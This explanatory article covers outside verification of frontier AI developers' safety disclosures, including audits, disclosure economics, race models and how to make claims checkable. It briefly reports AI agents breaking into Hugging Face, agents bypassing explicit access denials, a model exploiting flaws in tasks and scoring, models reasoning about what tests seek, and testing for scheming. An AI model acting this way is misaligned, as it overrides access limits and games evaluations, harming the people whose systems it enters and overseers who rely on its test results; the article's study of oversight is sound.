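# Third-party verification of safety disclosures by competing AI developers

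## What developers disclose about safety and who can check it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish statements about the models' risks, the safeguards around them and the things that have gone wrong. Any such statement to outsiders is a safety disclosure, and it is written by a company with a product to sell. Third-party verification means checking from outside the company whether a disclosure is true. Accounting, aviation and food safety have had outside checks for decades. The practice is so new in AI that *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and 46 others, said that auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist.

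### The kinds of disclosure

The most familiar kind of safety disclosure is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o1, a model released in late 2024, included results from two outside groups as well as the company's own. Apollo Research tested the model for scheming, which means working covertly against its developer's intentions, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave it tasks in autonomy and AI research. Both sets of tests appear in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's answers to a common questionnaire for AI developers.

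A safety framework is a standing policy rather than a report on one model. It covers which risks the developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that scores "High" on capability, and before it further develops one that scores "Critical".

In a risk report, a developer goes beyond test results to argue how serious a danger is. Anthropic wrote one on sabotage, or harmful acts a model might take on its own initiative. METR then reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance.

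An incident report describes something that went wrong in training, testing or use. In July 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported on the breach in August, as did three outside researchers, who had spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The details alarmed the field and increased demand for outside review. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the details also led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise independent evaluators "employee-like access".

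Developers disclose some safety information to governments in confidence. In August 2024 OpenAI signed voluntary agreements on testing and research with the US and UK AI safety institutes. In a few such collaborations, government testers have seen internal documentation and a model's chain of thought, the text it writes on the way to an answer. The public sees only the material that the company or the institute later releases.

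In all of these disclosures, the developer chooses the wording and often the level of detail. The Hiroshima questionnaire has an item on whether the company uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. OpenAI answered "yes" without elaborating, which may well be true, but readers cannot tell from the answer.

### Who relies on them

Users are the largest group of people who read safety disclosures. A hospital or bank that builds on a model needs to know how often it gives false medical information or deletes files it shouldn't, but few buyers have the expertise to test this themselves. They also face legal risk, because there is no settled standard of care and a court may later find that deploying the model was negligent. Investors are exposed to the same failures through the value of the company. Insurers are in a worse position than users or investors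 because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly measured. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm altogether. Governments read disclosures both as buyers of the technology and as its potential regulators.

Rival developers have their own reason to care whether safety disclosures can be checked. Suppose one company spends six weeks testing a model before release, and a competitor claims to have been just as careful. If the first company cannot verify the claim and suspects it is false, it may believe that those six weeks are losing it market share to a company that skipped the work. It then has an incentive to test for only three weeks and publish the same assurances. Customers cannot see the difference either, so nobody rewards the careful company for the extra testing. Economists call this adverse selection,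 and it can happen even when the first company acts in good faith, because doubt about the second is enough.

The literature on this subject starts with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. It listed questions that different parties might want to answer about AI systems. A user might ask about the privacy of a translation tool, and a regulator about the cause of a crash. A developer might ask whether it could verify that competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, warned in its summary of the report that claims nobody could check might fuel "competitive corner-cutting".

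"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof, since hardly any claim about a company's conduct can be proved. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technical checks around it, and very little because of its publicity about safety. It describes ten mechanisms that might play a similar role for AI, starting with third-party auditing and including incident sharing and secure hardware.

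The case that verification would ease the pressure on rivals is an argument from incentives. But a developer who learns for certain that a competitor has skipped its tests is under at least as much pressure as one who merely suspects it. Verification therefore reduces the pressure only when it shows that competitors have run their tests, or when somebody can act on finding that they haven't. The 2020 report partly acknowledges this, saying that the ability to verify claims would be insufficient on its own and that governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Miles Brundage, the first author of both reports, has since co-founded AVERI, a non-profit research institute for AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he gives the same motive, which is trust that competitors will keep to common standards so that nobody gets ahead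 by cutting corners.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, often as synonyms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues separate them as follows.

- **Verification** is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for the computing power that a developer used in training.
- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. It needs no prior claim.
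- An **audit** is a systematic process, based on evidence, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It ends in assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

OpenAI has said that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on its model GPT-4o before launch. A reviewer (any outside person or body that checks a disclosure) could verify that claim by counting the testers listed in the contracts. A reviewer who attacked GPT-4o with new prompts would be evaluating the model, and might learn a lot about it without learning whether OpenAI's number was right. An audit could include both verification and evaluation, and would have to end in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, with a stated degree of confidence.

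That last element matters because two audits of the same claim can differ greatly in effort. At the lower grades in the 2026 proposal, the reviewer takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest grade, the reviewer has independently checked enough to rule out both honest error and significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, the upper two grades are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

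### Why publishing more does not settle it

One problem with requiring developers to publish everything is that some of the most relevant details ought to stay private. A full account of how a model might help somebody make a chemical weapon, or of how the filters against such requests work, would help people who want to cause harm. Some developers already withhold their threat models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for this reason. Full publication could also expose trade secrets and customer data. Outside experts, even with a subscription, cannot test systems that a company uses only internally or gives only to selected customers.

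A test score means little unless readers know how long the testers had, which version of the model they used, whether the result carries over to ordinary use, and whether anybody softened or dropped an unfavourable finding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found in September 2026 that system cards often give little detail on these points. The same article describes a case in which the reviewer supplied the missing context. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release and had received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

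Publishing more documents would not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, because the work depends on access to people. However much a company publishes, it is also still assessing itself, and readers know that its safety staff face pressure to sign off in time for a launch.

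Publication is still valuable because it gives reviewers something to check, and the 2026 authors want companies to publish more than they do now. But they argue that someone with expertise and no stake in the answer also has to see the private evidence and report a conclusion that others can use without seeing that evidence themselves.

### Who the reviewers are

Non-profits are the most visible outside evaluators. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have all examined models from the leading developers, usually on one type of risk at a time. Commercial firms have begun to do this work too. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would work as embedded evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products under a separate business relationship. Government institutes, chiefly the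 UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have also assessed each other's systems.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any deeper assessment.

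Who should check developers' disclosures is disputed. Brundage, Avin and colleagues left the question open in 2020, listing several options that included an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, an audit conducted wholly within government, and private expert organisations. The 2026 paper favours private auditors under public oversight. It argues that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts or to keep up with the industry, and that leaving the task to the state would concentrate too much power over AI in one place. These points are reasonable, though some of its authors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce that would gain work from such a system. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, holds that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour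 without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Chronology to December 2026

- **April 2020:** Brundage, Avin and colleagues ask how a developer could verify its competitors' conduct.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI signs testing agreements with the US and UK institutes.
- **January 2026:** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues publish their proposal for frontier AI auditing.
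- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- **12 September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes embedded evaluators as a way to make an industry slowdown verifiable.
- **14 September 2026:** CNN reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing a joint body to test models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
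- **29 September 2026:** Technology executives sign a voluntary White House accord that includes internal and external reviews, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).
- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
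- **November 2026:** California sues OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- **3 December 2026:** The accord's signatories agree to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

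## How competition affects what developers disclose

Developers want customers to know how they tested a model only if they tested it carefully. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, mostly for product quality and company accounts. Their best-known result is that competition for customers can push nearly every firm to reveal what it knows, even without a law requiring it. That result holds only under strict conditions, few of which AI developers meet.

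### Unravelling

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, set out the argument that economists call unravelling. Suppose four AI developers have models with true safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 20. Customers know the four scores but not which firm has which. They will pay a firm one dollar for each point they expect its model to have. Each firm may publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

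Suppose four firms have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 20, and customers know these scores but not which firm has which. If all four stay silent, customers expect the average, 57.5, from each of them. The firm at 90 is better than that, so it publishes its score. The average of the remaining three is 46.7, so the firm at 70 publishes too. The last two average 35, so the firm at 50 also publishes. The firm at 20 gains nothing by publishing or by staying silent, because customers can work out its score either way.

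Now suppose that it costs a firm 20 dollars to publish a score that customers will believe. The table follows the same steps.

| Firms still silent | What customers expect of each | What the best of them earns by publishing for free | What it earns after a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 20 | 57.5 | 90 | 70 |
| 70, 50, 20 | 46.7 | 70 | 50 |
| 50, 20 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

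The process stops at the third row. The firm at 50 would keep 30 by publishing but would get 35 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does the firm at 20. Customers then pay the worst firm 15 dollars more than its model is worth, at the expense of a much safer firm.

Customers' expectations can also sustain either a norm of publishing or a norm of silence. At a cost of 30, a firm at 70 earns only 35 by staying silent if customers assume that any such firm would have published, so it publishes and keeps 40. If customers don't assume this, the same firm earns 46.7 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish.

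The unravelling argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can publish a false score. Grossman was describing statements that buyers can check after the purchase, with false ones punishable under fraud law. If a firm with a score of 20 could publish a 90 undetected, published scores would carry no information, and the firm with a real 90 could not distinguish itself. Unravelling therefore requires verification, which AI safety disclosures mostly lack.

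### Why unravelling fails

Verification is expensive because it involves fees, takes staff time and, above all, delays the release. The delay costs more when a rival is about to launch. The cost of 20 in the example could be entirely from two weeks of lost sales.

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) identified another kind of cost, the proprietary cost, which is the loss a company suffers when the information it publishes helps competitors. In his model, a manager discloses only news good enough to outweigh this cost, so a higher cost keeps more news private. Outsiders know this, so they can't assume that a silent manager has the worst possible news. Lenders face a similar problem in deciding whether to share records of good borrowers with other lenders. An AI developer's detailed safety report may show rivals what a model can do, how the developer achieved that performance in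 testing, and which safeguards it has found to work.

An outside reviewer can reduce proprietary costs by examining the details in private and publishing only a conclusion. Suppose that, of the 20-dollar cost in the example, 15 dollars come from what rivals learn and 5 are the reviewer's fee. If the reviewer keeps the details confidential, the cost falls to 5. The firm at 50 then earns 45 by publishing, more than the 35 it gets from silence, and only the firm at 20 stays quiet. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and security testers under controlled terms. The saving depends on whether rivals and customers will believe a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

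Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that silence can persist even when disclosure costs nothing, as long as outsiders are unsure whether a firm has anything to disclose. In a hypothetical market of 20 developers, five at each of the four scores, 12 (three at each score) have never run the test. Those 12 must stay silent, and their average score is 57.5. If the two tested developers at 50 and the two at 20 also stay silent, customers will expect a score of about 52 from any silent developer. The tested developers at 50 and 20 therefore do better by withholding their results than by publishing them, even though everyone is reasoning correctly.

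AI developers can often keep bad test results quiet, because testing is voluntary in many places and outsiders often can't tell whether it happened. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test at all. A reviewer could help without revealing any scores by confirming that a developer ran a given test on a given date. Customers would then know which developers have results, and a developer that withheld its results could no longer pass as one that hadn't tested.

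Everything so far assumes that readers draw the right inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders couldn't lie, revealing was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so the experiment removed the other obstacles to unravelling. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and receivers should answer silence with a guess of 1.

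Senders did reveal high numbers, but they often withheld low ones. This was sensible because many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, and senders' predictions about receivers were accurate on average. Receivers made this mistake when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. A bank's procurement department has more reason to think hard than laboratory players with small sums at stake, but it may also get less feedback. Someone who buys from a silent developer and suffers no harm learns little about whether the model was safe, especially if the danger is a rare catastrophe.

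In the four-firm example, suppose publication is free again, but some customers assume that any silent firm is average and assign it 57.5, while the rest reason correctly. The firm at 50 does better by staying silent if more than two-thirds of customers make this assumption. The firm at 20 does better by staying silent even if only a few do.

### Disclosure between rivals

In these examples firms compete only for a good reputation. Firms that also compete on price have further reasons not to disclose, which Board examined in *Competition and Disclosure* (2009). He considered two sellers whose products differ in quality and customers who differ in how much they will pay for it. If the weaker seller proves that its product is nearly as good as its rival's, customers see two close substitutes, and both sellers have to cut prices. If it discloses nothing, customers may still see the products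 as different. Board concluded that competition can undermine full disclosure even when disclosure is free.

A standard textbook model of such a market illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the better firm has a known score of 90, production costs nothing, and customers' willingness to pay for each point of quality is spread evenly from zero to one dollar. If customers know that the other firm's score is 70, competition drives that firm's price down to about $4.80. If they believe its score is 50, the firm can charge about $6.50. It sells slightly less at the higher price, but its profit is 25% greater, so a firm with a score of 70 earns more by keeping it private and letting customers believe it is 50.

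In *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (2009), Levin, Peck and Ye modeled two products that differ in quality and in ways that are a matter of taste, where disclosing quality costs money. They found that two competing firms disclose less, on average, than a cartel that controls both products. One reason is that a rival's price cuts reduce the gain from disclosure. In the standard model of two such sellers, a seller that proves its product is worth an extra $30 can raise its price by only $10, because the rival lowers its own price in response. A cartel faces no such response, so it keeps more of the gain and is more willing to pay for disclosure.

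These results undercut the assumption that more competitors will mean more openness, though they don't make a case for AI cartels, which would bring problems of their own. It is uncertain how well the results apply to AI, because both models assume that customers care about quality and pay for it, whereas the worst harms from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. If customers don't pay for protection against those harms, a developer has little to gain from proving that it provides such protection, however many rivals it has.

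### The race to deploy as a game

Competition also affects how much safety work there is to disclose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the danger as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes that definition and adds that companies may slide into a race without anyone deciding to neglect safety.

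An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), treats the race as a contest with a single winner. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing to another team, from 0 (it makes no difference who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

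Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a precaution of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.3. That would leave a 70% chance of disaster, but the team prefers it to certain defeat. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its precaution to 0.2. If enmity is 0.5, the follower minds defeat less, and the leader can choose 0.4 and still win. In general, the most precaution the leader can take and still win is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams end up taking none.

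In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, the risk also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for people who hope that openness will make the race safer, because system cards report capabilities and safeguards together. The model includes nothing like an outside reviewer who confirms a rival's precautions. It also covers a single winner-takes-all contest, while real developers release a new AI system every few months. Its result still suggests that reviewers should publish what they learn about a company's safeguards more freely than what they learn about how close it is to its next breakthrough.

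Whether verification alone can slow a race depends on what each firm wants to do once it knows its rival is careful. Each cell in the table below gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by being careful and 3 by rushing, perhaps because an early launch wins some customers but an accident would cost more than those customers bring in. If B rushes, A is better off rushing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both firms want the careful outcome, but either will rush if it distrusts the other. With these numbers, A will be careful only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will be.

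A reviewer can give A that confidence. Suppose A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to rush or be careful, and that the reviewer approves every careful firm but also mistakenly approves a quarter of the firms that rush. After B is approved, A should put the chance that B is careful at 80%, which is enough. If the reviewer approves 60% of the firms that rush, the chance is only 62.5%, and A rushes despite the approval. The review can change A's decision only if the reviewer approves less than half of the firms that rush, so a weak audit might not slow the race even if it catches some of them. For both firms to be careful, B also has to be confident about A, and each has to know that the other has seen the results.

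Now change one payoff, so that a firm earns 6 rather than 3 by rushing when its rival is careful.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A rushes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 2 by rushing, so proof that B is careful gives A no reason to be careful too. Verification helps only if it comes with a penalty large enough that the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds 2. If reviewers catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4, which is a careful firm's entire payoff. If they catch a quarter, it has to be more than 8. Better detection and larger penalties can substitute for each other, up to the limit of what a firm can pay.

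The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, a cancelled insurance policy or retaliation by the rival. If the rival retaliates by rushing its own releases, the public bears the risk of rushed models from both companies for as long as the punishment lasts, which is not true of a fine. Suppose that B retaliates this way and both firms earn 2 instead of 4 on each release. B has to keep this up for three releases before the threat outweighs the gain from a single violation if the chance of detection is one half, and for five if it is a quarter.

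Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them change the payoffs in these tables. A larger shared benefit raises the 4 that each firm gets when both are careful, and less exposure raises the 0 that a careful firm gets when its rival rushes. A smaller advantage from defecting lowers the 6 that a firm gets by rushing when its rival is careful, and greater shared harm from mutual defection lowers the 2 that each gets when both rush. The fifth factor is trust, the probability that each firm assigns to the other's being careful. It is the only factor that verification supplies directly.

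It is hard to know whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each of these proposals depended on several companies in several countries stopping at once on identical and verifiable terms, and none committed to going first. Firms in either game would make such statements, since even a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would like its rivals to stop. Developers' attitudes to penalties might be better evidence, because a firm in an assurance game needs only to know that its rival is careful, while a firm in a prisoner's dilemma needs something that binds its rival, such as a penalty.

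### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made an early promise of this type in its 2018 Charter. The company committed to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also said it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

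Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This matches the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause commitments, and one reviewer judged that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

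A promise to stop is more believable if it depends on what rivals do. A company that promises to stop no matter what its rivals do may not keep the promise when the time comes, and if everyone expects it to give in, the promise reassures nobody. A conditional promise can also deter rivals from cutting corners, since they know that doing so would release the company from its promise. But deterrence works only if everyone can observe whether the condition holds. Here, the company that wants to be released decides whether its rivals are behaving badly, and it has to judge from system cards and press releases that nobody has checked. An honest mistake could lead it to relax its safeguards, and a rival could then do the same. An outside verifier could establish whether the rival's safeguards are in place, which would remove the company's excuse if they are and trigger the condition on better evidence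 if they are not.

The timing of these retreats is consistent with competitive pressure but doesn't prove that it caused them. A company might also have decided that its old thresholds were badly drawn, or that a pause by one developer would not reduce the danger. Companies that try to relieve competitive pressure by agreeing on a common pace risk an antitrust claim. One such claim has already been filed against four developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

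### Late and missing system cards

Two releases from spring 2025 show how hard it is to interpret a late or missing safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that some people argued the promise didn't require a report on the day of release. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate card.

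In the simple version of unravelling, customers should have assumed the worst about both models. But for weeks outsiders faced the uncertainty that Dye described, because they didn't know whether Google had done any safety testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might have had bad results, results it hadn't yet written up, or no results at all. Two cases also can't show how common the practice is, or whether a rival's launch date caused the delay.

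Publishing a model card late also weakens the pressure to disclose. Customers make many of their decisions in the first weeks after a launch, so a developer that publishes a month later has kept its results private when they could have hurt its sales the most.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy, designed its index to counter this pressure by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that a poor record damages a company's reputation. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares that edition with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December of that year. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and "information sharing" is one of the six areas graded.

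| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D+ | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | C | D |
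| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | C− | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | not graded | D− |

The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 in December to 1.39 in July. The top three companies' scores barely changed, and most of the decline came from lower-ranked companies. Small differences between the editions mean little because the institute replaced some panel members and added two indicators on present-day harms.

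The index's graders are the sceptical readers that unravelling requires. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, and the panel gave each of them a D− or an F in that area. xAI answered the institute's questionnaire in 2025 but not in 2026, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D. Meta did the reverse, and its grade rose. Engagement with the questionnaire is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so part of these changes may be automatic.

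Four of the nine companies stayed silent about their frameworks anyway. They evidently preferred a bad grade from a panel of professors to writing and following a framework. Unravelling depends on how the people whose money a developer wants respond to silence, and there is little sign that customers choose models by their safety grades. OpenAI's case is slightly more encouraging, because candour may not have hurt its grade. It was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised the practice but still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

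The grades have two weaknesses as evidence about safety. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a firm could raise its grade by overstating its safety. The index also gives credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, so a company's grade for information sharing partly reflects its politics.

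Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes a more direct measure of openness, the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score what developers publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. An unknown part of the fall came from changes to the criteria and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers found companies disclosing less about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. A theory of proprietary costs would predict the first two declines, because rivals can learn from that information. But IBM scored 95 in the same market where xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so competition alone doesn't determine how much a company discloses.

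Law may explain some of the disclosure. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also tend to score slightly higher on the transparency index, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Over the same period, companies weakened their voluntary pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

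## Turning a disclosure into claims that can be checked

A system card might include the sentence "Extensive testing shows that our model reliably respects the restrictions users place on it." No reviewer could show that this is false, because "extensive" and "reliably" have no agreed meaning, and readers can't tell which version of the model the developer tested or what would count as a failure. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it actually tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Readers can't answer any of these questions from the sentence above, so the developer has to rewrite it.

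### Rewriting a vague sentence

The developer should start by defining the behaviour. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, tries to open a file and is denied access. The agent respects the restriction if it stops or asks for permission, and bypasses it if it tries another way to get the file. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar test from the GPT-6.2 system cards, which checks whether agents bypass explicit denials.

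The next step is to name the exact system. A developer usually has many versions of a model, and each can behave differently depending on its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could still use them. The rewritten claim therefore has to state the version, the harness, the tools and the safeguards.

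A checkable claim also specifies the test and its budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An agent that runs out of budget early also has fewer chances to break a rule, so a developer could get a reassuring result just by keeping the test short.

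To make "reliably" checkable, the developer has to put a number on it. Suppose it claims that the agent bypasses restrictions in fewer than 1% of tasks, and a reviewer runs 1,000 independent tasks. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would have only about a 3% chance of producing four or fewer bypasses, so a result that low is good evidence for the claim. If four is the most allowed, an agent with a true rate of one in 500 would pass about 95% of the time. Five bypasses would fail the test, even though it would take about 16 to show that the true rate is above 1%, because the developer made the claim and has to support it.

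Finally, the developer has to give the dates of the test and let reviewers see the evidence, because scores can mislead. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. In the restrictions test, an agent that declines a task immediately never encounters the restriction, so counting that run as good behaviour would overstate how well the model behaves.

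With all of this included, the claim might read:

> Version 4.1 of our model bypasses an explicit refusal of access in fewer than 1% of the office and coding tasks where it encounters one. This claim applies to the model at its highest reasoning setting, in our coding agent with standard tools and safeguards. We ran 1,000 such tasks between 1 and 14 February, with up to 10 million tokens for each, and found three bypasses. Reviewers may read every log and repeat the test on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind. If they find five or more bypasses, we will withdraw the claim. The claim expires on 1 September, or as soon as we change the model, its tools, its instructions or its safeguards.

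The new version is much narrower than the original. It covers only office and coding tasks, and even there the agent may behave differently in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about settings outside the test. OpenAI found that some models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect such models to behave better when tested. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a score may therefore be better evidence for "version 4.1 is better than version 4.0" than for an exact rate of 1%.

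For tests of capabilities and safeguards, OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting most of the details included in the rewritten claim. But the example is about a model's tendency to misbehave, and the playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate that.

### When a claim expires

The expiry condition is needed because a true claim can become false even when the model hasn't changed. In their 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues call one cause configuration drift, and warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a developer might relax a filter, give the agent a new tool or route some users to a different model. Any of these could change the risk while the version number stays the same.

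Under one proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, and a material change would automatically suspend or downgrade the finding until a reviewer reassesses it. Reviewers would check matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Aviation regulators already require an organisation to apply to amend its certificate when changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

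AI developers update their products far more often than aircraft manufacturers do, and reviewers have not agreed on how large a change should count as material. If every edit to an instruction cancels a finding, developers will spend their time renewing certificates, but if only a new model cancels it, most configuration drift will go unnoticed. A fixed expiry date, like the one in the example, is a crude safeguard against changes the developer missed or didn't report.

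### How many published claims can be checked

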